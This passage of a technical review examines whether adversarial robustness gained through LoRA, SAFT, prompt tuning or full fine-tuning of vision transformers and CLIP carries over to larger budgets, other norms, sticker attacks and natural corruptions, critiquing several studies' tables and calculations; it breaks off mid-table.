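
A tester could make the same mistake with LoRA by computing gradients on the backbone with the LoRA modules switched off. The ZOO result makes this unlikely for FullLoRA. ZOO queries the complete model, so if PGD had used gradients computed without the modules, ZOO would have lowered accuracy far more than PGD did.

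CLIP has a similar problem on the text side. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked pictures of six kinds of animal by lowering their similarity to a single phrase, such as "a photo of a platypus". Similarity to the phrase fell for every picture, but similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of them. When they also compared the descriptions with separate crops of each picture, similarity fell for 28.6%.

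One method fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacks against several text descriptions at once. With a budget of 1/255 in both training and testing, its average lead over the best earlier method across 15 datasets is 3.85 points under 100-step PGD but 1.17 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack lead is small, since the method's own average varied by about one point between training runs.

### Larger budgets after full training

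For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate network at each of several L-infinity budgets and tested every network at all of them. They updated all the weights. These are the AutoAttack results:

| Training budget | No attack | Tested at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 83.65% | 71.31% | 41.12% | 7.12% |
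| 2/255 | 91.11% | 82.85% | 75.03% | 51.65% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 80.64% | 74.22% | 56.07% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 74.32% | 68.10% | 56.97% | 31.29% |

The network still does fairly well when the test budget is twice the training budget. When tested at 8/255, a network trained at 4/255 reaches 86% of the accuracy of one trained at 8/255. That share drops to 23% when the test budget is eight times the training budget. A developer can train at a large budget to be safe, but this lowers accuracy on clean and slightly altered images.

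Robustness beyond the training budget is especially easy to overestimate with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. At 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 scores 20.50% under 20-step PGD and about a third of that under AutoAttack, whereas the network trained at 8/255 keeps nearly three quarters of its PGD accuracy under AutoAttack.

Hou and Liu's own proposal, the Threat Conditional Network, takes the expected budget ε as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the features F(x):

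(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

The addition increases the number of weights by only 4.6%, so it looks like a PEFT module, but training also updates the whole backbone. Each training step uses either clean images or a perturbation budget picked at random from those in the table.

This network scores 45.16% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, two points more than ordinary adversarial training at that budget, but 25.28% under AutoAttack, six points less. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, it is 13 points behind. Hou and Liu's AutoAttack results from 2/255 upwards contradict their claim that their network matches or surpasses the best ordinary one at every budget and under every attack. The unseen budgets they test, such as 5/255 and 7/255, are all below the largest training budget, so the test doesn't measure robustness beyond it. The defender also has to supply a value for ε without knowing what the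 attacker will do.

They found a similar pattern in a BERT text classifier under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. The budget limits how different the new words may be. Under attack at a limit of 0.9, accuracy was 7.0% for the model trained at 0.1 and 23.3% for the model trained at 0.9.

### CLIP at up to 4/255

Researchers usually train CLIP at 1/255, so even a test at 4/255 goes well beyond the training budget. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image encoder and one layer of the text encoder on ImageNet, using attacks against both broad categories, such as "canine", and specific ones, such as "wolf". They found that models from earlier methods, which trained only on attacks against specific classes, did poorly against attacks on broad categories with the same norm and budget.

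They also trained a version in which only visual prompts were trainable. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD, averaged over 15 datasets.

| Test budget | All image-encoder weights, trained at 1/255 | All image-encoder weights, trained at the test budget | Prompts only, trained at the test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 44.34% | 44.34% | 34.97% |
| 2/255 | 27.19% | 31.64% | 20.65% |
| 3/255 | 16.05% | 24.57% | 14.30% |
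| 4/255 | 9.92% | 19.04% | 13.54% |

Under attacks at 4/255, the model trained at 1/255 is about half as accurate as one trained at 4/255. However, training at the larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images from 62.14% to 38.75%. With prompts only, clean accuracy after training at 4/255 is 28.40%.

Dong and colleagues tested the prompts only at the budget used to train them, and Yuan and colleagues tested FullLoRA only at 8/255. We can therefore only infer from fully tuned models how either would do at a larger budget. Robustness seems likely to fall steeply, since it does so even with full tuning, but the fall could be more or less steep than in the table.

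The same experiments allow a direct comparison of prompts and full tuning under a new algorithm, AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues tested five methods at 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, training either the whole image encoder or only the prompts. In all 15 comparisons, the prompts kept a smaller share of their PGD accuracy under AutoAttack. With the team's own method at 4/255, prompts kept 69% and full tuning kept 77%. The losses in percentage points are often similar because the prompts start from a lower accuracy, so the evidence that prompts are really at a disadvantage is consistent but modest.

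Zhang and colleagues also trained the image encoder at 1/255 and tested their method at 4/255. It beat earlier methods by at least 1.52 points, but that margin doesn't show how much robustness remained at the larger budget.

In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained text prompts for CLIP on some classes of the Caltech101 dataset and attacked images of other classes at the same budget, 4/255. During training, the loss under attack stayed stable for the training classes but rose for the new ones. The experiment tested new classes, not a larger budget. The team thinks the prompts learn to undo the particular patterns that the attack produces on the training classes. If so, such prompts should also do worse against algorithms that produce different patterns, which would fit the AutoAttack results for Dong and colleagues' prompts.

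## Does it carry over to other norms, other kinds of perturbation and natural corruptions?

No published experiment appears to have adversarially trained the same backbone with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then compared the two models under L1, L2, patch or spatial attacks. Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used only L-infinity attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* has the closest evidence on new norms, but its only parameter-efficient method is linear probing, which trains just a new classification head. Other teams have tested LoRA models on corrupted pictures and on pictures with stickers. On the corrupted pictures, LoRA kept slightly more of its robustness to the familiar attack than full fine-tuning did, but the results with stickers are much harder to trust.

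### Forty backbones under five conditions

The *Guide* covers 40 pretrained backbones with 5 to 90 million weights. It fine-tunes each on six small datasets, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, that cover varied objects (Caltech101), aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite views of land. It trains each backbone with two objectives, standard adversarial training and TRADES, and in three ways: all weights for 50 epochs, all weights for five epochs, or only the head for 50 epochs. The training attack is a ten-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

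The tests cover clean images, common corruptions of medium severity, and attacks in L-infinity (4/255), L2 (2.0) and L1 (75). The *Guide* describes all five conditions as unseen, but the L-infinity test uses the same norm and budget as the training attack. Training also included random changes to brightness and contrast, which are both among the corruptions. The L1 and L2 tests therefore give the clearest evidence about new threat models.

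These attacks are milder than they sound. To save computation, the *Guide* runs only one of AutoAttack's four attacks on each picture, cycling through them. The L1 budget is also small for pictures of this size. It lets an attacker switch 75 of the 150,528 colour values from fully dark to fully bright, or one in 2,007, whereas the usual L1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 allows one in 256.

With all weights trained for 50 epochs, robustness carried over well on two of the six datasets, Caltech101 and the satellite pictures, where the best models stayed above 80% accuracy in all five conditions, including L1 and L2. The best combination over all six datasets averaged 66%. It used ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network, with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet) and TRADES as the fine-tuning objective.

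The *Guide* gives only combined scores in its tables and refers readers to the project's online repository for the accuracy under each norm. The combined scores don't show how much accuracy a frozen backbone kept under L1 or L2.

The architecture made a large difference. ViT-B, the model used in most LoRA experiments, averaged only 31%, although it was pretrained on the same images and fine-tuned with the same objective as the top-scoring ConvNeXt-B. Its low average may come from the delay in learning that Ngnawé and colleagues found in ordinary backbones rather than from poor transfer of robustness, since a model that hasn't learned the task scores badly in every condition.

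### Training only the head

Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, so whether robustness carries over depends heavily on the backbone. A suitable head may preserve a backbone's robustness to L1 or L2 attacks, but it can add very little if the backbone isn't robust.

The table shows the average accuracy over all six datasets and five conditions for some of the *Guide*'s combinations. "Robust" means that the backbone had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. The last column gives the score the *Guide* uses to rank models in which only the head was trained.

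| Backbone | Objective | All weights, 50 epochs | All weights, 5 epochs | Head only, 50 epochs | Ranking score, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, robust | Standard adversarial | 37% | 13% | 30% | 1,889 |
| ConvNeXt-T, robust | TRADES | 49% | 20% | 25% | 1,667 |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | TRADES | 55% | 11% | 11% | 1,484 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ordinary | TRADES | 12% | 2% | 2% | 1,387 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | TRADES | 60% | 24% | 27% | 967 |

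Training all the weights for 50 epochs gave a higher average than training only the head for all 80 combinations of backbone and objective, but the gap varied widely. With only the head trained, the robust DeiT-S (a small vision transformer) kept 82% of its fully tuned score, while the robust ConvNeXt-B kept 20%. Oddly, ConvNeXt-B did much worse than ConvNeXt-T, a smaller backbone of the same design. One possible reason is that the *Guide* allowed 140 minutes to search for good training settings for each combination, and a search of that length covers fewer settings for a large network.

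Summed over 30 accuracies, the best score is 19.79 with 50 epochs of full tuning, 9.13 with only a new head and 7.73 with five epochs of full tuning. The 50-epoch score is therefore 156% higher than the five-epoch score and 117% higher than the head-only score. The *Guide* gives these differences as 61% and 53%, which are about how far the two lower scores fall below 19.79, so it understates the advantage of 50 epochs of full tuning.

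The five-epoch results probably reflect speed of learning more than transfer. Learning was delayed at 4/255, so many of the *Guide*'s models had probably learned very little of the task after five epochs, whatever the attack.

The *Guide* concludes that robust backbones are the best choice when fine-tuning is constrained. Robust backbones take the top eight places in its ranking of head-only models. When all the weights are trained for 50 epochs, the highest-ranked robust backbone is ninth. The conclusion is plausible, but the leading head-only models got their robustness from full adversarial training on ImageNet, so their scores don't show whether training a few weights can create robustness that transfers.

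### Problems with the combined scores

The two ways of combining the results give different rankings. By total accuracy, a robust backbone is still first among the head-only models, but ordinary backbones are second, third and fourth. Accuracy on clean and corrupted images makes up 12 of the total's 30 terms. Swin-B, in third place, has a total of 8.00, the same as a model with 67% accuracy on clean and corrupted images and 0% under attack.

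The *Guide* ranks 80 combinations by Borda score. The best combination can earn up to 79 points on each of 30 pairs of a dataset and a condition. A combination that came first on all 12 sets of clean and corrupted pictures and last under every attack would earn 12 × 79 = 948 points. Swin-B has 967, about what one would expect from a model that does very well on clean and corrupted pictures but has almost no robustness to attacks. The robust DeiT-S has 1,889 points and must have earned at least 941 of them under attack, so it outperformed many of its rivals there.

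But a high Borda score doesn't always mean useful robustness. EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES ranks tenth among the head-only models, one place above Swin-B, although its total accuracy is only 0.54 out of 30. Random guessing would score about 0.55, because the datasets have between 21 and 196 classes:

5 × (1/102 + 1/21 + 1/196 + 1/37 + 1/100 + 1/101) ≈ 0.55

A classifier that gives the same answer for every picture is still right some of the time, and no attack can change its answer. It therefore outranks any otherwise accurate model whose accuracy falls to zero under attack. This is probably how EfficientNet-B0 reached tenth place.

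A third measure looks more like a test of transfer. For each dataset, the *Guide* ranks the models separately in each condition and uses Spearman's correlation to measure how strongly the rankings agree. It then averages the absolute values of the correlations and takes a high average as a sign of more uniform robustness. For full tuning over 50 epochs, the average is 0.795 out of 1.

Model rankings can agree perfectly even when hardly any robustness transfers. Suppose three models score 60%, 50% and 40% under L-infinity attacks and 3%, 2% and 1% under L1 attacks. The correlation is 1, though all three models have almost no robustness to L1. If the L1 scores were instead 1%, 2% and 3%, the correlation would be −1, but the *Guide* discards the minus sign and would also count it as 1. A high value means results in one condition help predict the order of the models in another, which is useful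 for choosing among backbones. Measuring how much robustness carries over requires the accuracies themselves.

In the same analysis, the clean accuracy of fully fine-tuned models was most closely related to their accuracy on corrupted images and least closely related to their accuracy under L1 attacks. This suggests that developers who choose a model by its clean accuracy learn little about how it ranks under L1 attacks.

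### LoRA modules and stickers

*Elytra* tests LoRA against a threat outside the usual norm balls. Its models classify traffic signs, and two of the attacks cover part of a sign with a square or round sticker. An optimiser designs the sticker's pattern to cause errors when the sticker appears at random positions, sizes and angles. Unlike PGD, which can change every part of the sign but only slightly, the sticker can completely change the colours it covers.

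The experiment starts with ViT-B and Swin-B models that have already learned to recognise the signs. It freezes their weights and trains a separate LoRA module of rank 16 for each of five attacks. It then tests every module against all five. These are some of the results, with ViT-B before the slash and Swin-B after it:

| LoRA module trained on | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Square sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
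| No module | 97.74% / 97.68% | 75.14% / 89.01% | 73.65% / 83.37% | 89.14% / 76.32% |
| PGD | 98.95% / 99.25% | 98.38% / 99.05% | 96.95% / 98.34% | 93.93% / 86.65% |
| Square sticker | 98.98% / 99.49% | 75.84% / 95.48% | 75.38% / 92.05% | 98.45% / 98.83% |

These results seem to show partial transfer from PGD to stickers. On both networks, training on PGD improved robustness to square stickers about half as much as training on the stickers themselves. The module trained on stickers barely helped ViT-B against PGD, but it gave Swin-B nearly two thirds of the improvement that PGD training gave.

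However, the attacks in *Elytra* have a serious flaw. *Elytra* computes the altered training images in advance, against the model without its LoRA module, and apparently does the same for the test images. An attacker with access to the finished model would attack the module too. The same flaw made the prompt-tuned models of Eskandar and colleagues look far more robust than they were. The scores of 98% may therefore mean only that the module has learned to recognise images designed to fool the model without it.

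The attacks also seem weak. The ViT-B without a module kept 73.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the ordinary models in Yuan et al. and Wang et al. scored 0% against it with a budget of 8/255.

Some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than from exposure to attacks. Every LoRA module also raised accuracy on unaltered signs, by 1.2 to 1.8 points, so the original models had probably not finished learning the task. Training another module on unaltered signs would show how much the extra training contributes to the gains against stickers. *Elytra* also doesn't include a fully tuned model in its comparison across attacks, so it can't show whether LoRA transfers better or worse than full tuning.

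Combining modules did not extend protection to new attacks. When *Elytra* averaged the modules trained on square and round stickers, the ViT-B model was 74.18% accurate under PGD, slightly less than with no module. Averaging all five modules reduced its accuracy on unaltered signs to 59.30%. Training the modules one after another, each on top of the frozen earlier ones, gave more than 98% accuracy in every test, but by then the model had trained on every attack in the comparison, so none was unseen.

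### Corrupted pictures without an attack

Wang and colleagues tested their models on versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severity levels. The table gives ViT-B's average accuracy over all corruption types and severity levels, with no adversarial attack.

| Corrupted dataset | No adversarial training | Full adversarial training | LoRA | SAFT |
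|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 86.81% | 76.16% | 70.73% | 73.98% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.51% | 52.85% | 50.19% | 51.99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 51.81% | 28.01% | 25.12% | 25.73% |

The model without adversarial training does best on all three datasets. Anyone who expects only natural corruptions would do better to leave out adversarial training, whichever weights it would update. These results are averages, so adversarial training may still help with particular kinds of corruption, such as noise.

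Much of the accuracy gap between the models on corrupted images already exists on clean ones. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the model without adversarial training scores 96.26% and the LoRA model 79.51%. Corruption reduces their accuracy by similar proportions, 9.8% and 11.0%. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained models lose a slightly smaller proportion of their accuracy than the model without adversarial training (17% to 18%, compared with 20%). On TinyImageNet, they lose a much larger proportion (52% for full training and 53% to 55% for SAFT and LoRA, compared with 36%).

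LoRA is the least accurate of the four methods on every corrupted dataset. But the share of its accuracy that it loses to corruption is at most 2.4 percentage points larger than with full training, and on CIFAR-100 it is slightly smaller. These figures provide no evidence that training fewer weights makes a model much more sensitive to natural corruptions.

### The familiar attack on unfamiliar pictures

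Wang and colleagues then ran 20-step PGD against the same models on pictures already corrupted at the highest severity. They also attacked new, uncorrupted pictures from CIFAR-10.1 and from CINIC-10, which contains ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The percentages in brackets in the table give each model's accuracy under these attacks as a share of its PGD accuracy on the original test pictures.

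| Test pictures | Full training | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 43.60% | 41.58% | 44.41% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 25.21% (58%) | 26.79% (64%) | 27.86% (63%) |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 25.05% (57%) | 27.10% (65%) | 28.20% (63%) |
| CINIC-10 | 22.54% (52%) | 23.32% (56%) | 24.30% (55%) |
| CIFAR-100, original | 24.42% | 22.25% | 24.84% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 11.37% (47%) | 11.43% (51%) | 12.49% (50%) |
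| TinyImageNet, original | 18.64% | 6.71% | 18.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 2.57% (14%) | 0.88% (13%) | 2.79% (15%) |

Under PGD, the LoRA model is two points behind full training on the original CIFAR-10 images but 1.6 points ahead on the corrupted ones. LoRA keeps the largest share of its robustness in every comparison except TinyImageNet, where its robustness was already very low on the original images, perhaps because of poor tuning. SAFT has the highest accuracy under attack on all five sets of new or corrupted images.

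This is the best available evidence that training fewer weights doesn't make robustness more fragile when the images change. It provides little evidence about new threat models, because the attack is still L-infinity PGD, the kind the models were trained on. The fog or blur moves the image far outside the original norm ball, but a fixed procedure generates it, and the attacker controls only the small perturbation added afterwards.

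The differences between the methods are also small. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. LoRA also does better than full training on CIFAR-10-C and CINIC-10, but all three tests use the same two trained models. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and another pair of models might show a different gap.

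Wang and colleagues also checked whether SAFT's choice of weights depends on the attack. They selected the most important 5% of weights separately with 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD, CW and AutoAttack, and any two selections shared between 83% and 92% of their weights. They take this as evidence that the selection reflects the model and not a particular attack. But the paper's attacks all use the L-infinity norm, so the overlap doesn't show that the same weights would matter for resisting an L2 attack or a rotation.

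### From blur to noise

Natural corruptions can be as different from one another as they are from attacks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on blur helps with noise. Blur removes fine detail from a picture, while noise adds fine detail that doesn't belong there. The model trains on pictures with a fixed amount of random noise or blur. The team calls this adversarial fine-tuning, although no attacker searches for the most harmful change.

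They fine-tuned six copies of a ViT-B/16 that could already classify ImageNet pictures, apparently updating all the weights. Each copy was trained on 10,000 pictures with one of three strengths of blur or one of three strengths of noise. The original model classified 64.9% of new blurred pictures correctly. Fine-tuning on mild, medium and strong blur raised this to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%. Fine-tuning on noise similarly improved accuracy on noisy pictures.

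Models trained on blur were hardly better than the original model on noisy pictures, and models trained on noise were hardly better on blurred ones. Accuracy on undamaged pictures barely changed. With 1,000 test pictures, the experiment could have missed a gain of a point or two, but a gain as large as the ten points on blur would have been obvious.

Gao and colleagues also looked for changes inside the network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features of each picture with those of its blurred copy. The two sets were about as similar in the original model as in the one trained on strong blur. However, the right class became the leading answer at an earlier layer in the trained model. The team suggests that the better accuracy may not depend on fundamentally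 different features.

This may help explain why noise remained a problem, since a model that had learned features less sensitive to damage in general might have improved on both. But the comparison covers only one late layer, and small differences there could still affect classification. The result is also a useful baseline for PEFT, because it shows that ordinary fine-tuning can fail in this way too. If a LoRA module trained on one kind of damage fails on another, the small number of trained weights is not necessarily the cause.

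## Does freezing most of the weights help or hinder transfer?

Freezing most of the weights could plausibly help or hinder transfer, and the experiments so far don't show which. Nearly all of them test robustness in the norm used for training. In that norm, training fewer weights often makes a model slightly less robust, but it hardly changes how much of the robustness survives a stronger attack algorithm.

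The hypotheses below differ in what they predict for unseen threats as the number of trained weights falls.

| Hypothesis | Reason | Prediction with fewer trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less overfitting | A few weights can't fit every quirk of the training attack | Robustness to unseen threats falls less than robustness to the trained one, or even rises |
| Preservation | Frozen weights keep the broad features of the backbone | Protection that the backbone already had survives |
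| Missing directions | Robustness needs weight changes that a low-rank update can't make | Robustness falls against trained and unseen threats alike |
| Crowding out | The training attack uses up the limited capacity | Robustness to unseen threats falls fastest |

### Overfitting to pictures or to an attack

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting. During long adversarial training, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) keeps rising on the training images, but on new images it peaks, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls. A common precaution is to keep the saved version of the network with the highest robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2022) did this in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* when they trained a ResNet-18 for 80 epochs.

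Wang and colleagues argue that SAFT, which trains about 4% of ViT-B's weights, slightly outperforms full training because updating few weights acts as a regulariser and reduces robust overfitting. This is plausible, but they don't report accuracy under attack on the training images or compare the best checkpoint with the last one. Their schedule also first cuts the learning rate at epoch 35 of 40, which leaves only five epochs for the kind of decline that Rice and colleagues saw, so there may have been little overfitting to prevent.

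They also varied the share of weights that SAFT selects. The last column below gives AutoAttack accuracy as a share of PGD accuracy.

| Weights selected | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.51% | 43.71% | 40.82% | 93% |
| 3% | 81.56% | 43.88% | 41.20% | 94% |
| 5% | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% | 94% |
| 7% | 82.66% | 44.71% | 41.68% | 93% |
| 100% (full training) | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% | 94% |

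Robust accuracy rises as the share of trained weights grows to 7%, but full training scores 1.1 points below the 7% setting under PGD and 0.5 below it under AutoAttack. Overfitting could explain the drop, but a difference this small may also be chance variation between training runs. Other comparisons are just as close. On ResNet-50, SAFT scores 49.32% under PGD and full training 48.95%. With the TRADES objective on ViT-B, SAFT is 0.2 points ahead under PGD and 0.3 behind under AutoAttack. Model size alone can't explain the results either, because full training is clearly better on Swin-B, which is about as large as ViT-B.

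Even a clear case of robust overfitting would be little evidence about unseen threats, because it concerns new images under the same attack. Networks can also overfit to the attack itself. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on FGSM, a one-step attack, suddenly loses its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM. If training fewer weights limits overfitting to an attack, a LoRA model trained on FGSM should resist this collapse better than a fully trained one, and testing this would take little compute. With PGD training, the last column of the table shows no such benefit, since the share kept under AutoAttack is the same whether SAFT trains 1% of the weights or full training updates them all.

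### What a higher rank adds

Full adversarial training changes a weight matrix by some amount ΔW. Any such change is a sum of rank-one pieces, which one can sort by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The best rank-r approximation of ΔW, the weight change from full fine-tuning, keeps the components with the r largest singular values σᵢ. Its Frobenius error is the square root of σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …, so a rank-32 LoRA module can nearly reproduce full fine-tuning if the singular values fall quickly, but not if they fall slowly. Even then, it may find a different robust solution.

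Neither of the two laboratories that trained LoRA on CIFAR-10 reports these sizes, but Yuan and colleagues measured how far their models' weights were from a fully trained model's. Plain LoRA hardly reduced the backbone's distance, and FullLoRA reduced it more. This is weak evidence, because networks with different weights can behave alike. Yuan and colleagues also merged FullLoRA's new normalisation into the backbone's own for the comparison, although in the real model it affects only the low-rank branch.

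Their results at four ranks are more informative:

| Rank | Trained weights | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 million | 84.52% | 49.26% | 45.10% | 91.6% |
| 16 | 2.46 million | 85.93% | 50.33% | 45.82% | 91.0% |
| 32 | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 51.38% | 46.94% | 91.4% |
| 64 | 9.62 million | 86.82% | 51.50% | 47.12% | 91.5% |
| All weights | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 52.85% | 48.26% | 91.3% |

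A low rank loses some robustness to the trained threat. Going from rank 8 to rank 32 adds 1.8 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, while going from 32 to 64 adds only 0.2. Full training is 1.1 points ahead of rank 64. This fits the idea that a low-rank update lacks a few useful directions, though most of the robustness requires very few directions.

There is no sign of crowding out, where a small module uses its limited capacity on patterns peculiar to PGD. If this happened, a rank-8 module should lose a larger share of its accuracy under AutoAttack than a rank-64 module does, but the shares are practically equal. However, AutoAttack, like PGD, was limited to L-infinity changes here, so the comparison doesn't cover other threat models. Yuan and colleagues could test those by running L1, L2 and spatial attacks on the models in the table, with no new training.

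Freezing most of the weights might also leave too little capacity for the MART objective to help, but the evidence is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, MART raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.6 points with full training but lowered it by 1.1 with SAFT and 0.6 with LoRA. They suggest that MART's reweighting of individual images works better when every parameter can change. Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results don't support this, since MART added between 0.7 and 0.9 points with full training, LoRA and FullLoRA.

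Wang and colleagues also blame the low rank for LoRA's deficit, and they cite a comparison with DoRA as evidence. DoRA splits each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction, trains the lengths and applies the low-rank update to the directions:

W = (W₀ + BA) · D

Here D is a diagonal matrix that gives each column its trained length. At rank 32, DoRA scores 40.29% under AutoAttack, compared with 38.63% for LoRA and 41.61% for SAFT. Since DoRA still trails SAFT, Wang and colleagues conclude that the low-rank constraint itself is the problem.

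The numbers point at least as much the other way. DoRA closes more than half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT without raising the rank of BA, and it adds only about 0.1 million trained weights. Nor is DoRA a clean test of rank, because its total change to the matrix is

W − W₀ = W₀(D − I) + BAD

and the term W₀(D − I) can have full rank. A better test would train plain LoRA at several ranks in the same set-up, with a suitable learning rate for each. Wang and colleagues used only rank 32, and their LoRA learning rate was probably too low.

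### Whether the same weights matter for every attack

SAFT chooses weights by their gradient scores, and a small share of the weights account for much of the total. The top 5% account for 67.7% of the total gradient size in ViT-B on CIFAR-10 and 43.2% in ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues call these weights robustness-critical and argue that they are an intrinsic property of the model. If the same weights mattered for every kind of threat, training them against one threat might also help against others.

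The argument rests on the overlap between selections made with different attacks. Other comparisons in the same paper help to put that overlap in context:

| Selections of 5% of the weights | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 20-step PGD and 100-step PGD | 92% |
| CW and AutoAttack | 83% |
| Start of training and ten epochs later | 56% |
| Gradients on attacked pictures and on clean ones | 31% |
| Gradients on attacked pictures and largest weights | 5% |
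| Two random selections | about 5% |

The critical weights overlap heavily between attacks, but the attacks compared are all L-infinity algorithms. The selection also depends more on the stage of training than on the algorithm. After ten epochs, little more than half of the critical weights are ones that SAFT chose at the start, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that being critical is an intrinsic property of the model.

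In another test, setting the critical 5% of a fully trained model's weights to zero cut accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights matter for much more than robustness.

The same test on a SAFT model included zeroing the largest weights. PGD accuracy fell from 54% of clean accuracy to 20% without the critical weights and to 30% without the largest ones. The two sets hardly overlap, yet zeroing either one damages robustness disproportionately, so robustness doesn't depend on the critical weights alone. Zeroing a weight removes its pretrained value as well as its adversarial update. Resetting it to its pretrained value would better measure how much the update contributed.

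Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence that the choice of weights matters comes from training on different selections of the same size:

| Trained 5% | No attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| Largest weights | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| Largest gradients on clean pictures | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| Largest gradients on attacked pictures (SAFT) | 82.55% | 44.41% |

The gap is huge, but the learning rate may account for much of it. With gradient g and mask m, one training step at learning rate η lowers the loss by about

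η · Σᵢ mᵢgᵢ²

SAFT picks the weights with the largest gradients, which makes this sum nearly as large as possible. The gradients of the critical weights are on average 13.5 times as large as those of a random selection (67.7% divided by 5%). With the same learning rate and schedule, the random 5% therefore learns much more slowly. Its 52.32% accuracy on clean images suggests it hadn't finished learning the task. Aurora, which trains 0.1% as many weights as full training, reached 76.09% in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. One would have to tune the learning rate for each of the other selections before concluding that they can't support robustness.

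### A test across norms

Repeating the overlap test with different attacks would show whether the critical weights depend on the threat model. The test could select the top 5% of weights in the same backbone under L-infinity, L2, L1 and small spatial-shift attacks. Selecting twice with the same attack but different random starting points would show the highest overlap to expect. The 31% overlap with clean gradients is a useful lower reference. If the L1 selection overlapped with the L-infinity one by no more than that, it would have little to do with resisting attacks in general.

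High overlap would still not be enough, because two threats may require the same weight to move in opposite directions. SAFT's score discards the direction by taking the absolute value of each gradient. Let gᵃ be the average gradient under the training attack and gᵇ the average gradient under an unseen one. A small training step against attack a changes the loss under attack b by about

−η · Σᵢ mᵢ gᵢᵃ gᵢᵇ

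Updating weight i to resist attack a also improves robustness to attack b if the product gᵢᵃgᵢᵇ is positive, and reduces it if the product is negative. Freezing therefore helps transfer if most of the weights it stops have negative products, and hinders it if most have positive ones. A fair comparison with full training would divide the sum Σᵢ mᵢgᵢᵃgᵢᵇ by the progress against the training attack, Σᵢ mᵢ(gᵢᵃ)².

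This calculation applies only to small steps, and the products will change during training. The final check would be to train models with SAFT, with LoRA and by updating all weights until they reach the same L-infinity accuracy, then attack them in the other norms.

### What ordinary fine-tuning erases

A backbone or a partly trained model may already have some robustness, which further training could destroy. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked robustness during fine-tuning in a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned it only on clean images, using seven methods and five datasets, and repeatedly attacked it with 15-step PGD at a small L-infinity budget of 1/255.

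On Caltech256, a dataset of varied objects, most methods reached about 90% accuracy on clean images within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10%. This pattern resembles robust overfitting, but there was no adversarial training, and robustness began to fall while clean accuracy was still improving. Li and colleagues think the model first uses its pretrained features and then learns fragile details of the new dataset.

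They also offer a simple model to explain why training more weights should be worse. Each of d weak features points towards the right label with strength s, plus random noise. The pretrained classifier gives every feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires

s ≥ 2.33/√(k + d)

With full fine-tuning, k equals d, so the classifier could rely on weaker features, which are easier to attack.

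The calculation contains an error. When k equals d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which can't change the sign of the output or the accuracy. The mistake is to treat the added weights as if they acted on new, independent features. With the correct variance, the condition is

s ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k)/(d + k)

This gives 2.33/√d both without fine-tuning and when k equals d, so the model provides no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be more fragile.

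The experiments don't show a simple effect of the number of trained weights either. For each method, Li and colleagues took the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy at any point in training and computed the area under the curve they form, where a larger area is better. In the table, BitFit trains only bias terms, an adapter is a small added layer, and Compacter is a more compact adapter.

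| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
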